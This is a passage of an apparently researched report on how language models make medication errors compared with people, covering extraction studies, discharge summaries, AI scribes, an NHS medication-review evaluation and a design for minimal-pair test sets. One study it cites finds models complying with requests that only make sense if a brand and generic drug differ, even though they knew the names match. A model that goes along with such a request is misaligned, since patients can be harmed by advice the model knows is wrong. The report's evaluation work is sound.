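Nothing suggests that this happened at Amazon. Bayati treats near misses as a proxy for errors, which is reasonable if pharmacists check as carefully as before. But pharmacists may check a fluent, standardised direction less carefully than a clumsy one, and the researchers had no direct feedback from patients. A pharmacy could separate the two explanations by rechecking a random sample of the prescriptions its pharmacists had approved.

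In *Using AI to improve medication safety*, Westbrook, Wabe and Raban (2024) accept that language models can translate the archaic language of prescriptions into plain English, but they argue that reducing medication errors for patients requires broader interventions. Figures in Pais's paper support their argument. More than 75% of medication errors occur when clinicians prescribe medicines or when staff give them to patients, and even perfect directions would leave most of those errors in place.

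### Verdicts on schedules and links

Models get the frequency wrong even when the text is typed and clear. Gemini, for example, changed a single dose of furosemide to a daily one. People make similar errors through typing slips and fatigue, which models don't have, so this mechanism *recurs in another form*. No published study appears to have measured how often a current model changes methotrexate from weekly to daily.

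Whether language models attach a dose or schedule to the wrong drug is *untested*. ZuoyiGPT swapped dates, which makes the error plausible, but the extraction studies don't separate values taken from a neighbouring drug from values that are wrong for other reasons.

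## Drugs left out and stopped drugs carried forward

A medication list can have the right dose beside every drug and still be dangerous if it leaves out a drug the patient needs or includes one that a doctor has stopped. Suppose a hospital doctor switches a patient from atenolol to metoprolol, both of which are beta blockers and slow the heart. If the discharge list leaves out metoprolol, the patient may go home without either drug. If it includes both, the patient may take both, and their heart rate or blood pressure could fall too low.

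Hospitals try to prevent these errors through medication reconciliation, which means comparing all the records of what a patient takes to produce one correct, current list.

### How people lose, repeat and revive drugs

At admission, a doctor or pharmacist builds the medication list from the patient's memory, the boxes they brought and the records of their GP and pharmacy. Eye drops may be left out if the patient forgets to mention them and nobody asks. When the patient moves between wards, staff may forget to restart a blood thinner that a surgeon paused, or may continue a sleeping tablet meant for two nights. At discharge, someone has to merge the home and hospital lists, and the same drug can appear twice, once as Losec and once as omeprazole, its generic name. A stopped drug can return if someone copies the old list without the order to stop, or misreads "D/C", which can mean "discontinue"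 or "discharge".

Researchers call any difference between two medication lists a discrepancy, then check whether someone intended it. *Medication Reconciliation at Discharge from Hospital*, a systematic review, describes a study that found discrepancies in 87.2% of cases but unintentional ones in 5.4% of discharge reports. Nearly all the differences were deliberate changes to treatment, so copying the old list unchanged would have been wrong for most of these patients.

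In *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation*, pharmacists listed 334 medicines for 65 patients, while physicians listed 189 for the same patients. The researchers counted 145 unintentional discrepancies, which equals the difference between those totals. If each discrepancy was a missing drug, the physicians missed 43% of the medicines that the pharmacists found.

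Other hospitals report very different rates. In *Medication discrepancies among hospitalized patients with hypertension*, about 47% of patients at a Jordanian teaching hospital had at least one unintentional discrepancy. *Incidence of Medication Discrepancies and Its Predicting Factors in Emergency Department* reports 77.5%, and an average of 4.12 discrepancies per patient. The average was 0.55 in *Study of Medication Reconciliation Process at the Time of Admission*, at a hospital that had electronic records and ran reconciliation workshops for its doctors. Some of this variation is because the researchers counted different things.

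Omission was the most common unintentional discrepancy in all three of these hospitals. It also made up 84.6% of the errors in the discharge study. Patients with errors in that study had been taking more long-term medicines at admission than patients without errors (7.5 on average, compared with 6.2). In a Spanish study of 1,150 patients that the same review covers, however, only 17% of the errors were omissions and 64% were incomplete prescriptions.

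Software has not clearly solved the problem. *Impact of electronic medication reconciliation interventions on medication discrepancies at hospital transitions* pooled three studies that reported the average number of discrepancies per patient, and found no significant difference between electronic reconciliation and usual care.

Many human omissions happen because the drug was never written down. A language model that reads only documents will also miss such a drug. Tests of models measure only whether a model omits drugs that are in the text it receives.

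### The same record in four formats

Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, tested whether the layout of a record affects how many current medicines a model finds. Synthea, a program that simulates medical histories, generated 200 patients aged 40 to 75, each with at least ten years of prescriptions and between 1 and 16 active medicines (median 5). The records used FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data that gives each prescription a status, such as "active" or "completed". Synthea adds a new entry for every refill, so a handful of drugs could produce hundreds of entries.

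Pator converted each record into four formats:

- **Raw data:** the original nested fields, in a format designed for computer programs.
- **Table:** one row per prescription, from oldest to newest.
- **Plain sentences:** one sentence per medicine, with the active ones first under the heading "Currently active medications".
- **Timeline:** one line per prescription, from oldest to newest, with the status on each line.

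Five open models read every record in every format, for a total of 4,000 runs. They had to return the names of all the active medicines and nothing else. The table shows the average F1 scores.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Raw data | Table | Plain sentences | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8) | 0.636 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Mistral-7B (7) | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.859 |
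| BioMistral-7B (7) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (8) | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (70) | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.874 |

BioMistral, which had extra training on medical papers but none in following instructions, mostly produced garbled text or repeated the prompt. The other three small models did best with plain sentences, although the gain over raw data was not statistically significant for Phi.

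The sentences may have contributed little to the better result. That format also listed the active medicines first, under their own heading, so a program had already done most of the sorting. Pator didn't test sentences without the heading, or a table with the active drugs grouped at the top.

The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored highest on raw data, but the difference from its score on plain sentences was not statistically significant, and raw data may not be better at all. With plain sentences, the model produced 197 perfect lists and three answers that the scoring program couldn't read. With raw data, it produced 196 perfect lists and four that were missing at least one drug. Hospital software would detect an unreadable answer immediately, but a list with one drug missing looks complete.

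Llama's low score on the timeline is partly due to strict scoring, which counted a name as correct only if it matched the record exactly. Llama sometimes added a code number to a correct drug's name, and each of these answers counted as both a fabrication and an omission. These altered names made up most of its 73 wrong entries in that format.

#### Whether omission was the main error

According to the paper's abstract, average precision exceeded average recall in all 20 combinations of model and format, so the models left out drugs more often than they added them. In the paper's results, however, precision was higher in only 15 combinations and tied with recall in the other five. BioMistral accounts for four of the ties, with zero on both measures, and the fifth is Llama-3.3-70B with plain sentences.

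The 15 remaining combinations still support the finding, and strict scoring can't explain it. For each patient, precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of correct names, so precision is higher than recall only if the model's list is shorter than the true one.

Small models missed more drugs as the medication lists grew. Mistral-7B found 96% of the drugs for patients with one active medicine but only 24% for patients with 11. Llama-3.1-8B fell to about 80% for patients with ten or more. Pator puts the limit for small models at roughly 7–10 active medicines, while Llama-3.3-70B remained nearly perfect up to 16. The percentages for the longest lists are uncertain because few of the simulated patients took that many drugs.

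The length of a patient's history made no difference. Pator concludes that the small models had trouble writing long answers rather than reading long records. Many of the drugs they left out were common. When given raw data, Mistral-7B missed the blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide in 34 of the 53 patients who were taking it.

All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and Pator ran them in compressed form, so current models may not have the same limit. The records were also much tidier than real ones. Every prescription had a status label, and no model had to work out from a doctor's note that a drug had been stopped.

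### Why long lists go wrong more often

Even a model that handles long answers well will make more mistakes on longer lists, because each drug is another chance to make one. If a model gets each drug right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all n drugs right is pⁿ. At 99% per drug, it gets a list of ten entirely right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

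| Drugs on the list | 97% per drug | 99% per drug | 99.9% per drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 74% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 54% | 82% | 98% |

Real errors are not fully independent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 97.2% of items right in MIMIC-Note-Extract. If its errors had been independent, about 75% of ten-drug lists would have been perfect, but the actual share was 84.8%. The errors probably clustered in difficult records, although differences in list length would also account for some of the gap.

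### Recognising that a drug has stopped

In a clinic note, the only sign that a drug has stopped may be a phrase such as "switched from atenolol to metoprolol". Shao, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Medication Extraction and Discontinuation Identification from Electronic Health Records*, tested 12 models on three collections of notes. GPT-4o had the highest average F1 scores when the models received no worked examples:

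| Task | GPT-4o's average F1 |
|---|---|
| Find the medicines | 94.0% |
| Classify their status | 78.1% |
| Do both | 72.7% |

The combined score is close to the product of the other two (0.940 × 0.781 ≈ 0.73), which is roughly what we would expect if the model's errors in status were unrelated to its errors in names.

The results also depended on the notes. Llama-3.1-70B had the best combined score on two collections, with 76.2% on one and 60.2% on another. Worked examples generally helped, while asking the models to reason step by step had inconsistent effects. These F1 scores don't show separately how often a model called a stopped drug current and how often it called a current drug stopped. There appear to be no comparable results for the strongest models of late 2026.

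A status score also depends on how researchers define the labels. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (2022) used three labels: active, discontinued and neither. "Discontinued" included drugs that were temporarily on hold, and "neither" covered allergies and drugs that a doctor was only considering. A model therefore gets full credit for labelling a blood thinner "discontinued" when a surgeon has only paused it. If the next medication list leaves the drug out permanently, the patient could have a stroke.

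That study's annotators also had to search for difficult cases, using words such as "switch" and "side effect", because only about 5% of the passages in a sample described a change of treatment. Most drugs in ordinary notes continue unchanged, so a model that always answered "active" would often be right but would miss every stopped drug.

Training on labelled notes can help with related tasks. The best models in *Contextualized Medication Information Extraction Using Transformer-based Deep Learning Architectures* (2023) had F1 scores of 0.98 for finding medicines, 0.94 for classifying medication events and 0.91 for classifying their context. Shao's study used different tasks and notes, so its scores are not directly comparable with these.

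#### When the note and the official list disagree

A model may also get a drug's status wrong because it has only part of the record. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 27,552 mentions of medicines in clinic notes with the same patients' coded medication histories. Only 16.7% of the mentions had an exact match in the history for the same visit.

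The share rose to 90.2% when the researchers also accepted the same ingredient or a drug in the same broad category, up to 30 days before or after the note. But matching by category could pair two different drugs, such as atenolol in the note and metoprolol in the history, and hide a change that a reconciler needs to see.

Jiang and colleagues also report an audit of 1,000 mentions, of which 582 were usable. The drug labels agreed with the audit in 92.1% of the usable cases, but labels for the action, such as starting or stopping the drug, agreed in only 53.3%. The surviving records don't show whether independent human reviewers did the audit, so this is weak evidence, though it is consistent with Shao's results.

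Patients sometimes stop taking a drug on their own, and the official list still shows it as active. *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* (Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify why a drug was stopped and who decided to stop it. The models identified the reasons accurately but were less consistent about whether the patient or the clinician had decided. A pharmacist needs to know both, because a doctor may still want a patient to take a drug that the patient quit over its side effects.

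### What summaries leave out

Summarising means leaving things out, so researchers need clinicians to judge which omissions are errors. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows. In each, a language model wrote notes from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations. Fifty doctors helped check the 450 notes. They found unsupported content in 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, and judged that the notes wrongly omitted 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts.

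The two percentages have different denominators, which makes omissions look less common than they were. There were 1,712 omissions and 191 fabrications, or about 3.8 and 0.4 per note. The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A fabrication was more likely to be major, but there were still over three times as many major omissions (286) as major fabrications (84).

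For comparison, Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average. About 30% of the fabrications were negations, which could include changing "no longer takes aspirin" to "takes aspirin", but they don't report medication errors separately, so we can't tell whether any of the negations involved drugs.

The instructions greatly affected the number of errors. An earlier prompt produced 24 major omissions and 4 major fabrications across the 25 notes. A revised prompt, which asked for every medicine with its dose, frequency and reason and made many other changes, reduced these to 10 and 1. Another workflow had the model first extract a list of facts and then write the note from that list. It raised major omissions to 47 and major fabrications to 25. Splitting the work into steps can add omissions because the second step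 cannot use facts that the first step missed.

#### Medication errors in 100 emergency summaries

Some of the medication errors can be separated from the rest in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to summarise the notes of 100 patients discharged from a San Francisco emergency department. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors. Reviewers found omissions in 47%, fabrications in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%.

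Few of GPT-4's errors involved medicines:

| Error involving medicines | Count |
|---|---|
| Left out part of the medication history, such as antibiotics or oestrogen | 4 |
| Invented a plan to continue medicines as prescribed | 3 |
| Left out allergies | 2 |
| Recorded paracetamol as given when the patient had not received it | 1 |

A few others fall under broader headings, including a nitroglycerin spray that the patient never received and a concern about a paracetamol overdose that the summary left out. Most of the fabrications didn't involve drugs. In 15 cases, for example, GPT-4 filled in words that the hospital had removed to protect the patient's privacy.

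If the doctor had just stopped a drug, the patient could read the invented plan to "continue medications as prescribed" as an instruction to keep taking it. The reviewers rated the potential for harm as low across all the errors, averaging 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it wrote each summary from a single note, which is easier than combining the records of a whole hospital stay.

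#### Discharge instructions that lost the changes

Patients often rely on their discharge instructions to learn which drugs have changed. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to write these instructions from discharge summaries. One version received a 21-word prompt, and the other received a 587-word prompt that specified the content and style.

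In one case, the doctor had written instructions to take less amlodipine, stop hydrochlorothiazide, replace atenolol with metoprolol, and use two blood thinners. The version from the short prompt left out all the medication instructions. The version from the detailed prompt mentioned metoprolol and the blood thinners but not the order to stop atenolol. A patient with atenolol tablets at home might then take both beta blockers.

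The researchers chose this case to illustrate a safety problem, so it doesn't show how often models omit an order to stop a drug. Two physicians also rated the safety of 40 pairs of instructions. They judged 34 from the short prompt unsafe, compared with two from the detailed prompt, but only 16 from the detailed prompt were safe without changes. These ratings cover the whole document, including advice on diet and warning signs.

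In another case, the researchers classed a mention of Valium as a fabrication because it did not appear in the doctor's instructions, but the model had worked from the discharge summary, which may have mentioned the drug. Suspected fabrications need checking against the source the model used, because a correct detail can be missing from another person's summary.

### AI tools that write visit notes

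AI scribes have to identify which parts of a conversation still apply by the end. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and sorted 618 verified findings into 17 types of error. The findings are not all distinct errors, and one scribe wrote two notes for each consultation.

SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation from this study in which the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then decided on a wrist brace instead. The scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied. The same error could happen with drugs. If a doctor says "amlodipine, no, let's try ramipril", the note could list amlodipine even though the doctor rejected it.

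A note can also present a completed treatment as a current one. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of a scribe in a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic, describes a draft that included advice to continue chemotherapy, although the patient had only talked about their past cancer care. The same scribe transcribed pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid, as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. This speech recognition error is an omission because it removes the drug from the note without substituting another.

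Some systems record wrong information more often than they leave information out. The camera-equipped scribe in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* made 36 errors of the first kind and only ten of the second. Twenty of the 36 were in the drug's name, strength or form, directions or reason for use. For example, it recorded a capsule containing dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin. Seeing the packaging probably helped the scribe avoid leaving drugs out entirely.

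Official testing of 20 AI scribes in Ontario found that nine invented information and 17 missed key details about mental health, according to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. The results don't include a separate rate for missing medicines. Will Falk, a healthcare consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the tests took place several years ago and that newer scribes are better. That is a fair reason not to use the results as a measure of current products, but his objection doesn't include a newer error rate.

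### Verdicts on missing, repeated and stopped drugs

People often miss a drug because the patient doesn't mention it or nobody asks, while models have omitted drugs that were in the text they were given. Longer lists make omissions more likely for both people and small models. Llama-3.3-70B did not omit more drugs as lists grew to 16, but this result comes only from simulated records with clear status labels.

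Duplication is untested. Pator's records contained many repeated entries for the same drug, so the study could have counted duplicates, but it reports only precision, recall and F1. It also doesn't show whether models list a drug twice under its brand and generic names.

Models also carry stopped drugs forward, though not in the same way as people, who may copy an old list that nobody has updated. A scribe turned past chemotherapy into current advice, and a model that wrote discharge instructions left out the order to stop atenolol. These are individual cases, and Shao's status scores don't separate stopped drugs marked as current from the reverse error, so the rate at which current models carry stopped drugs forward is unknown.

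## Where the human catalogue stops helping

People and models both leave out drugs and keep listing drugs that have been stopped, so a catalogue of human errors is a fair guide to what a tester should look for. However, some causes of human error don't apply to models, and models make some errors that pharmacies have had little reason to record.

### Human causes that models don't share

A technician near the end of a long shift may type "daily" instead of "weekly" in a direction they would have copied correctly that morning. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes a related pressure on pharmacists in China, who have to check growing numbers of prescriptions in limited time and are more likely to overlook something. A model doesn't get tired, so if the software sends it one prescription at a time, it processes the thousandth of the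 day the same way as the first.

Interruptions cause errors because people lose their place. After a phone call, a technician may skip a line or enter one twice. A model receives the whole text at once, although the software around it can cut off a long answer before the last few drugs.

Similar packaging can lead someone to take the wrong box from a shelf, but a model that reads only text has no access to the packaging. Systems with cameras are an exception, since the camera-equipped scribe described earlier may have confused similar-looking products.

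Reports of errors made by tired or interrupted technicians are useful mainly for the wrong outputs they describe, because a tester can't reproduce fatigue or interruption by changing the words of a prescription.

### Drugs that don't exist

Suppose a medication list includes "dimicillin 500 mg PO BID". Dimicillin is one of the fictitious drugs that Mo and colleagues invented. A pharmacist who tried to dispense it would find no such product on the shelf or in the ordering system, and would have to look it up or phone the prescriber. A language model has no stock to check, and it can write about dimicillin as fluently as about ampicillin, using the "-cillin" ending as a cue. Nothing forces the model to stop unless the software looks up the name or the instructions give the model a way to mark it as unknown.

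Some of the researchers who tested GPT-4o on prescription shorthand have also studied whether language models can tell fabricated medications from real ones (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Drug or Pokémon?*). Real brand names are often invented words, so a reader can infer little from spelling alone.

When a model accepts a fictitious drug as real, much of what it writes may be true of another drug. Mo and colleagues checked the claims in 70 such answers. In 22 answers every claim matched a real drug, in 15 none did, and the other 33 mixed real facts with invented ones. Often the model had treated the fictitious name as another name for a real drug and given it that drug's properties. A reviewer who looked up the facts without checking the name could find them all correct.

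Better knowledge of drugs may not solve this. *When helpfulness backfires* tested models with requests that made sense only if a brand name and its generic name referred to different drugs. Models that could match the two names still complied, and those in the GPT-4 family complied 50 times out of 50. These models are now old, but the result shows that a model can have a fact without using it to refuse a request.

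Instructions can make models less likely to accept invented medical terms. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models fictional patient cases, each with one invented disease, symptom or test. The models often repeated the invented term and confidently explained it. A one-line warning in the prompt reduced the average rate of such answers from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. The invented terms were not drugs, so a medication list might give different results.

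Models can also fill gaps where the source contains nothing. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* reports that models asked about a medical image that was not attached made up a diagnosis 18% of the time instead of asking for the image. The closest result for prescriptions is older and comes from T5, a language model that Pais and colleagues trained to rewrite directions. When given incomplete directions, T5 added wrong dosage forms and verbs, and in one example it wrote an unrelated direction. The metformin order that broke off at "take 2 tablets in" would be a good test of whether newer models do the same, because "the evening" is a likely ending that the prescriber didn't write.

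When a model doesn't recognize a drug name, the safest response is usually to copy the name exactly and flag it. Deleting it would be risky, because a drug approved after the model's training will look as unfamiliar as an invented one.

A person who handles the prescription later may not catch the error either. *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用* (山下, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes a study from Lille University Hospital in France in which 44% of resident doctors trusted disease names that an AI had invented. So clinicians who see an unknown name in a plausible AI-written answer, and don't have to find the product, may be less likely than pharmacists to stop at it.

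### False statements in a doctor's note

A note can also contain a false statement about real treatments. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million queries. For some queries, doctors inserted one piece of false advice into each real discharge note, such as drinking a glass of cold milk every day to soothe the oesophagus. Other queries used health myths from Reddit or fictional patient cases. The models had to detect whether the text contained false information.

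With neutral wording, the models accepted the false advice in discharge notes 46.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the Reddit posts. Adding that a senior clinician had confirmed the statement made them more likely to accept it, but saying that many people supported it reduced acceptance by almost 20 percentage points on average.

The researchers concluded that models give too much weight to clinical language. The effect of the authority claim supports this, but the gap between notes and Reddit posts is weaker evidence because the two contained different false statements. Popular myths attract public corrections, which may be in a model's training data. Nobody would have had a reason to publish corrections of advice that a doctor made up for the experiment.

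Acceptance rates also varied widely between models. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements across all the sources, while some models, including the small Gemma-3-4b-it, accepted more than 60%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every query. The 46.1% average is therefore of little use for judging the best models of late 2026.

For extraction, accepting a false statement isn't necessarily an error. If a doctor wrote "methotrexate 20 mg once daily" for arthritis, a faithful copy has to say "daily", even though the order is probably a dangerous mistake. The model should copy the order as written and question it, rather than silently correct it or pass it on without comment. A faithful copy scores well on precision and recall, but these metrics don't measure whether the model raised a question, which is the part of a pharmacist's job that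 would protect this patient.

### A medication review of 277 NHS patients

Raising the right question requires judgement about the patient. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on this. The study tested medication review (deciding whether a patient's treatment is safe and what to change) rather than extraction.

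The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. They drew 300 patients from the records of more than two million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, deliberately including many with known prescribing risks, and excluded 23 because of data problems. For each of the remaining 277, the model received the coded record in date order, listed any problems and proposed what to do. An experienced clinician then marked its answers.

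The clinician found that 206 patients had a problem that needed action, and the model had flagged all of them. It had also flagged 12 of the 71 patients who needed no action. But flagging a patient is much easier than getting the details right:

| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Problem present, and model flagged the patient | 206 of 206 |
| All problems correctly identified | 121 of 206 |
| All problems correct and intervention correct | 71 of 206 |
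| No problem present, and model flagged none | 59 of 71 |

The model was completely right for 130 patients (71 + 59), or 46.9%. Among patients who had a problem, it was completely right for only 34%.

#### What went wrong

Normand and colleagues identified 178 failures and sorted them by cause. Of these, 25 (14%) were factual errors and 153 (86%) were failures to apply knowledge to the patient or the setting.

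| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acted despite uncertainty | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate because of an interaction, without consulting the specialist |
| Applied a guideline that didn't suit the patient | 49 | Advised a frail 80-year-old to restart four heart medicines that had been stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstood UK practice | 30 | Treated two strengths of ramipril as an accidental duplicate |
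| Stated something false | 25 | Thought that Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, contained clopidogrel |
| Chose an unsafe way to reach a sensible goal | 23 | Advised stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

The ramipril patient took a 2.5 mg dose and a 1.25 mg dose together because no single product supplies 3.75 mg. The researchers had told the model that duplicate prescriptions are often deliberate for this reason, but it still advised stopping the smaller dose. The model made a different mistake about Monomil XL for each of three patients, implying that the drug contained clopidogrel in one case, was a calcium channel blocker in another, and was an opioid in the third. A drug database would probably prevent the Monomil errors, but it wouldn't show whether a frail patient should restart a statin.

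Most of the failures would have caused little harm, even if staff had followed the advice without checking it. The clinical rating was no harm for 48.3% and mild harm for 43.5%. The one potentially severe failure was advice to stop verapamil immediately for a patient who needed it to control their heart rate. The instructions gave "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of a well-written intervention for another situation, which may have encouraged the error.

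#### How far to trust the figures

The clinician saw the model's answers while reviewing each patient, which probably made agreement more likely. To estimate this effect, the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. It flagged patients again 96.4% of the time if it had flagged them at first, but it left patients unflagged only 62.9% of the time if it had originally found no problem. At those rates, the expected agreement with the clinician on whether a patient had a problem was:

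(206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) / 277 ≈ 87.8%

The actual agreement was 95.7%, about eight points higher. The perfect detection rate is also less certain than it looks, because we would expect a new run to miss about seven of the 206 patients (206 × 0.036). The answers were consistent in quality across the ten runs for only 14.2% of patients, so a model can be unreliable from one reading to the next even without fatigue or interruption.

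The 86% figure depends partly on the study's design. The records contained codes but no free-text notes, so they often lacked the patient's prognosis and wishes. The model couldn't ask questions or look anything up, and it had instructions to be decisive. But the clinician had the same records and could recognise when more information was needed. The secure computer system couldn't run the largest models available, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

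#### What this means for summaries

An extraction program can copy both ramipril lines without interpreting them, but a model that writes a summary has to determine whether the second line matters. If it removes that line as a duplicate, the recorded dose falls from 3.75 mg to 2.5 mg. If it lists the frail patient's four stopped medicines as gaps in treatment, the next doctor may restart them.

Error catalogues offer little help with these choices. They can show that staff sometimes list a drug twice, but a rule that removes every repeated name would create the ramipril error. The tester needs clinicians to decide which details each record's summary must keep. No one has tested how often models make such errors when summarising, and the rate in Normand's study can't be used as an estimate, because a summary usually doesn't have to recommend anything.

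### Facts that are in the record but go unused

In the NHS study, the record lacked some of the relevant context. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use information that is in the record. Its 1,547 multiple-choice questions come from the hospital records of 584 patients. Each question gives the patient's history, allergies and home medicines, then the tests, scans and prescriptions up to a particular moment. The model must choose what the doctors prescribed next, including the dose and route.

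Each question also had five wrong options, designed so that only the patient's details ruled them out. For a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, one wrong option might be amoxicillin-clavulanate. It treats pneumonia, so a model that overlooked the allergy could easily choose it. A doctor reviewed 95 of the wrong options and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate and the rest debatable.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1 score of the 16 models, 77.10%, but it chose exactly the right set of medicines only 46.10% of the time. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 58.90%, although it scores more than 89% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Extra medical training raised F1 by at most 2.2 points. Chen and colleagues reviewed individual errors and found that even leading models sometimes missed information stated in the record, and sometimes identified it but failed to draw the right conclusion.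 Scores also fell later in hospital stays, when there was more history to read.

Choosing a treatment is harder than copying one, so these scores are not estimates of extraction accuracy. The review of errors is more relevant to summaries. A model can write as though a patient had no allergies even when its input lists one, so checking that the model received the right page is not enough.

### Doses supplied from memory

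If a note names a drug but gives no dose, a model can supply the usual one from its training. This fabrication is most dangerous for patients whose doctors have chosen an unusual dose, for example because of poor kidney function.

Models can get the usual dose wrong too. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians, recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine. It also summarised research that didn't apply when asked about managing a miscarriage. OpenEvidence searches for information, so the wrong dose may not have come from the model's memory alone. One wrong dose doesn't give an error rate, but it is a good reason for a model to leave the dose blank when a prescription omits it.

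### How much testing the catalogue can direct

No study has measured what share of models' medication errors a human catalogue would predict, so any division of testing effort is a judgement. For extraction from typed text, a reasonable starting point is to spend about half the effort on errors from the catalogue. It supplies realistic names, abbreviations and schedules, but typed text removes many of the visual triggers for human errors. The other half can go to errors that depend on the model or its software, such as accepting an invented drug, filling in a blank field or giving a different answer when the record's format changes.

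The catalogue deserves a larger share, perhaps two thirds, when the input is handwriting or speech, because more of the human triggers remain.

For summaries, drawing a third of the test cases from the catalogue is probably enough. The catalogue can suggest cases with stopped, duplicated and missing drugs, but writing a summary is mostly a matter of deciding what this patient's next clinician needs to know. Once a hospital or pharmacy has error counts from its own documents, it should use those counts to replace these starting shares.

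## Turning the catalogue into a test set

A catalogue entry records what one person wrote and what another person read. A tester can turn it into a prediction that a model given the same text will return the same wrong answer. Checking the prediction takes six steps:

1. Choose the trigger, such as a drug name or an abbreviation from ISMP's lists.
2. Write a minimal pair, which is two inputs that differ only in the trigger.
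3. Write down the correct output for each input and the wrong output that the catalogue predicts.
4. Put both inputs into realistic notes.
5. Run the model several times on each note.
6. Count how often the predicted error occurs, separately from all other errors.

The third step has to come before the model runs. Otherwise testers may be tempted to decide afterwards that a strange answer must have been a look-alike error.

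### A test for hydralazine and hydroxyzine

ISMP pairs hydralazine, the blood pressure drug, with hydroxyzine, the antihistamine. Patients can take either as a 25 mg tablet three times a day, so the dose doesn't show which drug is right. The test note contains the line "hydralazine 25 mg PO TID", where TID means three times a day. The control note has "captopril 25 mg PO TID" instead. Captopril also lowers blood pressure, and the dose is ordinary for it, but the name "captopril" looks nothing like "hydroxyzine".

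The rest of the note is the same in both versions. It describes a blood pressure check, lists two other medicines, and mentions that the patient took hydroxyzine for itching until last year. The model is instructed to list the patient's current medicines, with each name as written, and may mark any field as unclear. The correct drug is hydralazine in the test note and captopril in the control. Based on the catalogue, we expect a model to return hydroxyzine for the test note.

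Suppose a tester writes 300 different notes in both versions, and two models give these made-up results:

| | Hydroxyzine in place of hydralazine | Hydroxyzine in place of captopril |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Model B | 9 of 300 | 9 of 300 |

Without the control notes, the two models would look identical. Model A makes the mistake only when the names are similar, so the human error *recurs*. Model B makes it just as often with captopril, so it is probably mixing up old and current medicines. For Model B, the human error *recurs in another form*, and a fix for similar names wouldn't help.

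The matched notes also make it easy to check whether chance could explain the difference. If the names had no effect, a note that failed in only one version would be equally likely to fail in either. All nine of Model A's failures were in the test version, and the probability of a split that extreme is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%. Six failures, all in the test version, would meet the usual 5% threshold (3.1%), but five would not (6.3%).

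The tester should then reverse the pair, with hydroxyzine as the current drug and a new control. This can show whether common names tend to replace rare ones, as they did when Lambert's volunteers listened to recordings. MDedge notes that ISMP's list already prints each pair in both directions. To find out which names a model has probably seen more often, a tester could copy the method in *When helpfulness backfires*, which ranked generic names by how often they appeared in four large public collections of training text.

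### A test for "TIW"

ISMP's list supplies most of the notation test, because the safer wording in each entry can serve as the control. For example, ISMP recommends writing "3 times weekly" instead of TIW (three times a week, misread as three times a day).

A suitable prescription is "azithromycin 250 mg PO TIW", a schedule that some doctors use to prevent flare-ups of chronic lung disease. The correct total is 750 mg a week, while the misreading gives 5,250 mg. This test needs three versions of each note:

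| Text in the note | Correct frequency | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| TIW | three times a week | the predicted error, if the model returns "three times a day" |
| 3 times weekly | three times a week | a problem with weekly schedules in general |
| TID | three times a day | an answer from memory, if the model returns "three times a week" |

If the model fails on "TIW" but not on "3 times weekly", the abbreviation is the likely cause. If it fails on both, the tester should check the output form before blaming the model, because a form that accepts only doses per day cannot record the right answer.

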